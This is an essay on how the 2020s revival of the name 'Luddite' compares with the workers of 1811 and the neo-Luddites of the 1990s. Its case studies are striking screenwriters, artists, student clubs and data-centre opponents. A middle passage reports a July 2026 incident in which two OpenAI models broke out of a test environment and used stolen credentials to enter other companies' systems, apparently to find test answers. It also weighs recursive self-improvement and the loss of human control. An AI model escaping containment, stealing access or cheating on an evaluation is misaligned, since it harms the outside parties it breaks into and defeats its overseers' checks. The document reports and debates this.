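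The same vagueness about what "AI" means helps the optimists, who can use one kind of AI to excuse another. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, has said that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". Luccioni and LaCroix answer that climate researchers mostly use small predictive models, while large language models account for the current rush to build data centres.

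Jones called neo-Luddism the mirror image of the internet boom, and Luccioni and LaCroix likewise think that alarm and hype support each other. None of their 193 references is to Jones, so this is a resemblance, not influence. Their account differs from his in that, by 2026, the same executives were offering both hope and dread. In Jones's account of the 1990s, the hope came mostly from industry and the dread mostly from its opponents, with Joy as an awkward exception.

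Their criticism fits the graffiti better than the letter. The signers named a fairly definite activity, automated AI development, and asked for tools to control its pace, which could cost their employers money if governments ever used them. Luccioni and LaCroix reply that costly rules can protect big companies from smaller rivals. That is possible, but a person can benefit from a warning and still be right. Calling the alarm a "panic" also assumes that it is out of proportion to the danger, which AI-risk advocates dispute.

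An incident in July 2026 shows the disagreement most clearly. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Nolan, they were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the models had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, afterwards said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

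Luccioni and LaCroix argue that talk of "rogue" agents turned OpenAI's own security failures into a quirk of the technology. They have a point, since OpenAI's staff trained the models, built the test environment and failed to contain them, and it was Hugging Face that detected the intrusion. Ordinary negligence law might cover much of this. But Luccioni and LaCroix also understate what happened when they describe the agents as going online "to examine datasets" on Hugging Face, which leaves out the break-in.

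AI-risk advocates reply that OpenAI's negligence does not explain everything, because nobody at OpenAI had decided to steal from Hugging Face. The AI system did so on its own, which the shearing frames that the Luddites broke could not have done.

"Autonomous" seems to have two meanings in this argument. One is that technology as a whole has a direction which people can only welcome or resist. Jones denied this, and the Hugging Face incident does not count against him, because people chose to build the models and could have chosen otherwise. The other is that a particular system can take steps that none of its makers chose. Jones's history of stocking frames and *Frankenstein* gives no reason to doubt this, and by 2026 it had happened. The critics of technology he wrote about were wrong to talk as if all machines did this, but the claim that two named models did it can be checked against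 a record of their actions.

Luccioni and LaCroix could accept that some AI systems do unexpected and dangerous things without treating "AI" as a creature with a will. Their argument would lose very little, since a company seems more responsible for the damage if it releases something it cannot control. AI-risk advocates could stop saying "rogue" when they mean that a company's safeguards failed, and could say who decided to run the test. They could also accept that a future catastrophe is no reason to put off questions about wages or power stations.

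The harder case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing their successors. If it went far enough, people might have less and less control over the direction of the technology, and the autonomous technology that Jones treated as a myth would become more or less real. Jones could still answer, with Jaron Lanier, that believing in it helps to bring it about, because each company races in the belief that the race will go on without it. David Krueger, an AI researcher who worries about this outcome and whose nonprofit is called Evitable, seems to agree that it is not inevitable. He told Nolan that it would be "insane" to "fully hand over the controls" to a system unless it was clearly aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its developers intended.

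## Are the self-described Luddites of the 2020s closer to 1811 or to the 1990s?

The writers who revived the name "Luddite" in the 2020s are closer to the workers of 1811. People who try to live as Luddites are often closer to the neo-Luddites of the 1990s, because they mainly give up some technology. The people who behave most like the workers of 1811, such as Hollywood's striking screenwriters, mostly don't call themselves Luddites.

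### Taking back an insult

The Luddites had defenders before the 2020s. The historian Theodore Roszak wrote in the 1990s that if the Luddites had never existed, their critics would have had to invent them. Jones later said much the same of the neo-Luddites. The neo-Luddites also tried to reclaim the name, though Loeb thinks they left "about half a bookshelf worth of books" and no lasting movement.

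The newer writers start by correcting the history. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, kept being called a Luddite for his critical stories. In 99% Invisible's *Blood in the Machine*, a podcast episode about his book, he said he eventually looked into the word and found an organised movement with a good case against its employers. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, used to assure audiences that he was not a Luddite before he criticised technology. After reading Merchant, he wrote that maybe he was one. The name has since become fairly respectable. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published *We should all be Luddites*, and Salon published *It's time to reclaim the Luddite* in July 2026.

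### What Mueller, Merchant and Sadowski take from 1811

Gavin Mueller, a media scholar, treats Luddism as something workers have kept doing for two centuries, whether or not they used the name. He wrote *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) "to make Marxists into Luddites", since Marxists had seldom criticised technology, and to make critics of technology into Marxists. He takes from the historical Luddites the idea that a fight over machines can create a movement, because people who raided workshops together came to see their common interests against their employers. He also takes the phrase "Machinery hurtful to Commonality" from a threatening letter in Ned Ludd's name, as a test that judges a particular machine by what it does to ordinary people.

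Mueller's later examples include the Watertown Arsenal strike, in which Congress took the workers' side, and the post-war resistance to automation, often led by women and African Americans whom the official labour movement had marginalised. He wants a "decelerationist politics" that would slow technological change while workers organise. Loeb admires the book but has doubts about its example of hackers, many of whom Mueller calls "Luddites to the core" because they know computers well enough to subvert them. The croppers had that kind of expertise too, but Loeb suspects that many self-professed Luddites will scoff at the idea that buying drugs with bitcoin is Luddism.

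In *Blood in the Machine* (2023), which is mostly a narrative history, Merchant stresses how much the workers tried before they broke anything. Parliament repealed the laws they asked it to enforce, and employers refused their request to bring in the machines gradually. Even then, the workers usually sent a letter first, and they spared the hand looms and other machines that the trade had used for generations.

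Merchant then draws parallels with Amazon's warehouses and with companies that hire workers through apps. *If Only the Luddites Had Won* (2024), in the anarchist magazine Fifth Estate, quotes the moral from his afterword that gig-app executives, not robots, are threatening your job. Mueller, reviewing the book for the *New York Times*, thought that Merchant's emphasis on regulation and fair treatment might not be enough. He wrote that escaping the future Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk have planned "might require a few hammers", in a passage that HOLO's *What Tech Workers Can Learn from Luddite Histories* (2023) reprints.

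Jathan Sadowski, who teaches information technology at Monash University, built *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025) around two figures. The mechanic knows how a machine works and how to repair it, while the Luddite knows why it was built, whose purposes it serves and when to take it apart. Sadowski told Hendrix (2025), in *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism*, that the historical Luddites were both. He said that when several owners kept the same kind of machine in one building, the Luddites would smash those of an owner who underpaid people and spare the ones next to them. The gig-mill had been around for more than a century before the Luddites attacked it, so they can hardly have objected to the invention itself.

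Sadowski calls AI the latest attempt at a "perpetual value machine", which would make unlimited profits for its owners without any workers to pay. In January 2025 he thought that suppliers and management consultants were pushing AI on a public that had not asked for most of it. That claim looks weaker now. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, accuses AI companies of turning shared knowledge into private wealth, but concedes that nobody can still call the technology all smoke and mirrors. Sadowski's worry about the owners still applies if AI works, and is if anything more serious.

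Sadowski concludes that a machine does not deserve to exist if it does irreparable harm and nobody can feasibly re-engineer it. Jones also recommended re-engineering particular technologies, so they would probably disagree mainly about harmful machines that cannot feasibly be re-engineered. A reviewer for Red Pepper, a British left-wing magazine, worried that Sadowski's argument might lead to "an individualised and abstract politics of refusal". Jones made much the same criticism of the neo-Luddites, and some of what self-described Luddites now do supports the reviewer's concern.

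### Strikers, refusers and neighbours

Merchant told Selinger during the Hollywood strikes of 2023 that the writers and actors were "doing Luddism". The studios wanted the right to have AI write scripts. Merchant expected the scripts to be so bad that studios would still need writers to fix them, but studios could pay less for a rewrite than for an original script. Nottinghamshire owners had used cut-ups in a similar way, accepting a worse product to pay skilled workers less.

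Merchant thought most of the writers would have been happy with ChatGPT if they could decide how to use it. The Los Angeles news site LAist reported that their union, the Writers Guild of America, won a guarantee that AI could not be credited as a scriptwriter. The Luddites of 1811 could not bargain this way, because Parliament had banned unions. Merchant also applies the name Luddite to the illustrators who asked newsrooms to ban exploitative uses of generative AI.

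Artists who refuse AI on their own are harder to match to either period. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Jordan Taylor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. They recruited on Reddit and Twitter and invited both positive and negative views. Nine artists disliked generative AI, most of them strongly, and two liked it. Eight never used it. The artists were mostly in their twenties, and only one made a living mainly from art, so they can't represent professional illustrators or queer artists in general.

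Some of the self-described Luddites' complaints would have made sense to a stocking-knitter in 1811. They objected to companies training models on art without the artists' consent, and to employers using AI to cut artists out. One expected that managers would allow only two days for a job that used to take a week. But they also said that AI art had no soul, or that it separated a work from the person who made it. Several made art largely as gifts for friends, and their objections to AI went well beyond pay.

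The artists mostly resisted AI by not using it. One felt guilty for having once asked a chatbot to explain a technical concept. Another had stopped posting art online and shared it only in person. The researchers regard this as collective resistance because the artists refuse out of solidarity with one another. That is partly persuasive, but a company won't notice most private refusals. The artists mostly recognized this themselves. One described fan-fiction writers who put "do not scrape" requests above their stories, and doubted that the requests would stop anybody.

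Policing AI also hurt other artists. People who checked pictures for extra fingers sometimes accused artists who had drawn the whole picture themselves, and some artists now record time-lapse videos as proof. The Luddites seem to have been more accurate in choosing which frames to break.

These artists were not against technology in general. Some liked the strange, broken-looking images that early AI models produced. A science-fiction writer used AI for pitch letters but never for stories, and an embroiderer had no objection to machine embroidery, since nobody tried to pass it off as handwork. The comparison to the Luddites came from the researchers, not the artists.

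Young people who call themselves Luddites are often closer to the 1990s than to 1811. The Luddite Club began among high-school students in Brooklyn, many of whom replaced their smartphones with flip phones and met in a park to read and draw. NPR reported in June 2026 that Luddite clubs were spreading on college campuses, among students worried about social media's effect on mental health. In New York that month, anonymous activists were running "The Summer of Ludd", a series of events free of social media.

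The activists borrowed their anonymity from the original Luddites, and the club members do act together, which must make it easier to live without a smartphone at 17. But they act as consumers, abstaining for the sake of their own attention and peace of mind. Loeb argues that staying off social media at weekends may help an individual but does not counter what technology does to a society. He also points out that the Luddites attacked their machines while they were new, before everyone relied on them. Most of the club members' classmates already depend on the technology the clubs are resisting.

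Teachers have used the name in both ways. Brad East, a theologian at Abilene Christian University in Texas, keeps screens out of his classroom and tells other teachers they may ignore AI. He calls this "Luddite pedagogy", and one teacher can practise it without anyone else's agreement. Charles Logan, T. Philip Nichols and Antero Garcia are nearer to 1811 in *Teach like a Luddite* (2025). They complain that products sold to save teachers time often leave them managing the product instead of teaching, which is a grievance about skilled work that a union could bargain over.

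Opponents of data centres have little need to call themselves Luddites. NPR reported that in June 2026 New York moved closer to a law that would pause construction of new data centres. Opponents commonly complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution, and someone could support a pause for any of those reasons while still using chatbots.

Set against Jones's four contrasts, the main cases look like this:

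| Case | Collective or individual? | Target | Producers or consumers? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking writers | Collective, through a union | Studios' use of AI for scripts | Producers | Pay, credit and control |
| Queer artists | Mostly individual, out of solidarity | Generative AI, especially if trained without consent | Producers, though few live by their art | Fair treatment and human connection |
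| Luddite clubs | Collective abstention | Smartphones and social media | Consumers | Attention and mental health |
| East's pedagogy | Individual | AI and screens in class | A producer, as a teacher | Students who read and think for themselves |
| Data-centre opponents | Collective, through legislation | New data centres | Neither; they are neighbours | Lower bills, clean air and water |

Only the writers match the workers of 1811 in every respect. The data-centre opponents are the next closest, and their environmental concerns are about a local water supply rather than a simpler life. Neither group has much need of Ned Ludd, because the writers already had a union and the data-centre opponents can press for a law, whereas students who have given up their phones need some name for what they have in common.

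### Has the revival made a new myth?

Jones complained that Kirkpatrick Sale had turned men in a trade dispute into Romantic rebels mourning a lost paradise. Merchant avoids Sale's worst mistake, since the Luddites he describes are neither environmentalists nor enemies of technology. But some of what Jones disliked survives in Merchant's account. Floreani (2023), in *Justice, death or revenge*, noticed that Merchant "revitalises the legend" in dismantling the myth.

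The self-described Luddites of the 2020s still idealize the past, but more modestly than those of the 1990s. Merchant told 99% Invisible, Selinger and NPR that before the factories, cloth workers could stop for a walk in the garden and sing while they worked. On the podcast he put their usual week at about 30 hours. He added that the work was hard, and he told NPR that the walks in the garden happened in "the most ideal of circumstances". But many stocking-knitters were already poor before the first raids, and rented their frames from the men who bought their stockings. Williams is more careful with a similar story, comparing AI companies to the landowners who enclosed England's common land but acknowledging that the commoners had been desperately poor beforehand.

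Merchant also gives the movement individual heroes, above all George Mellor, the young cropper who led the attack on Rawfolds Mill. Jones traced this habit to Byron's generation and regretted it. But a narrative historian needs characters, and Mellor was a real person.

Merchant may have found a weakness in Jones's argument. He says that few power looms were running when weavers first grew angry about them, and that people were reacting to the machines' "long shadow". If he is right, some Luddites were rebelling against the future, as Sale claimed in his title and Jones denied. This applies mainly to the weavers of Lancashire, because the wide frames of Nottinghamshire and the shearing frames of Yorkshire were already in use.

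The larger danger is that the name may come to cover almost anyone. In *We should all be Luddites now*, the political scientist Dave Karpf much prefers Merchant to Sale, whom he calls "reflexively anti-technology". His modern Luddites are "critical technologists", such as Chris Smalls, who organised Amazon warehouse workers, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru. Karpf defines a Luddite as someone who thinks about power and demands that society take seriously who shares in the gains from technology. That definition covers most trade unionists and many economists, including some who have never objected to a machine. Karpf also says that the Luddites influenced *Frankenstein*, a connection that Jones spent much of a chapter arguing against.

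The revival's defenders can reasonably reply that the Luddites made a myth of themselves. Kevin Binfield, who edited their writings, told NPR that they had no actual leader but that a mysterious one was more threatening. Loeb adds that the Luddites left letters and songs but no manifesto, so other people have always had to work out what Luddism means. Jones granted some continuity with the original Luddites even to Sale and the anti-globalisation protesters, so he could hardly deny it to a screenwriter whose employer wants to use a machine to pay her less.

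So the revival does have a myth, in Jones's sense of a story that shapes what people do, but it relies less on the doubtful parts of the story than Sale's version did. Merchant's argument about wages and bosses would be just as strong without the lost paradise. Sale needed that paradise because he was asking people to go back to something like it.

People with different politics can use the corrected history too. Robert Bellafiore, of the Foundation for American Innovation, reviewed Merchant's book in *Learning From the Luddites* for the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative site. He accepts that the Luddites were not against technology as such, but he doesn't want a new uprising against employers, and he doubts that anyone should copy a movement that lost badly. Merchant can answer that the Luddites did not lose everything, since some Nottingham owners agreed to restore the old wages.

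Bellafiore's best point, though, is that the government decided the outcome in 1812 by sending thousands of troops. Nothing about the stocking frame settled who would win. He concludes that people still have to decide whether and how to use each new tool, although technology's admirers like to describe its progress as unstoppable. He takes no side on whether Parliament chose well.
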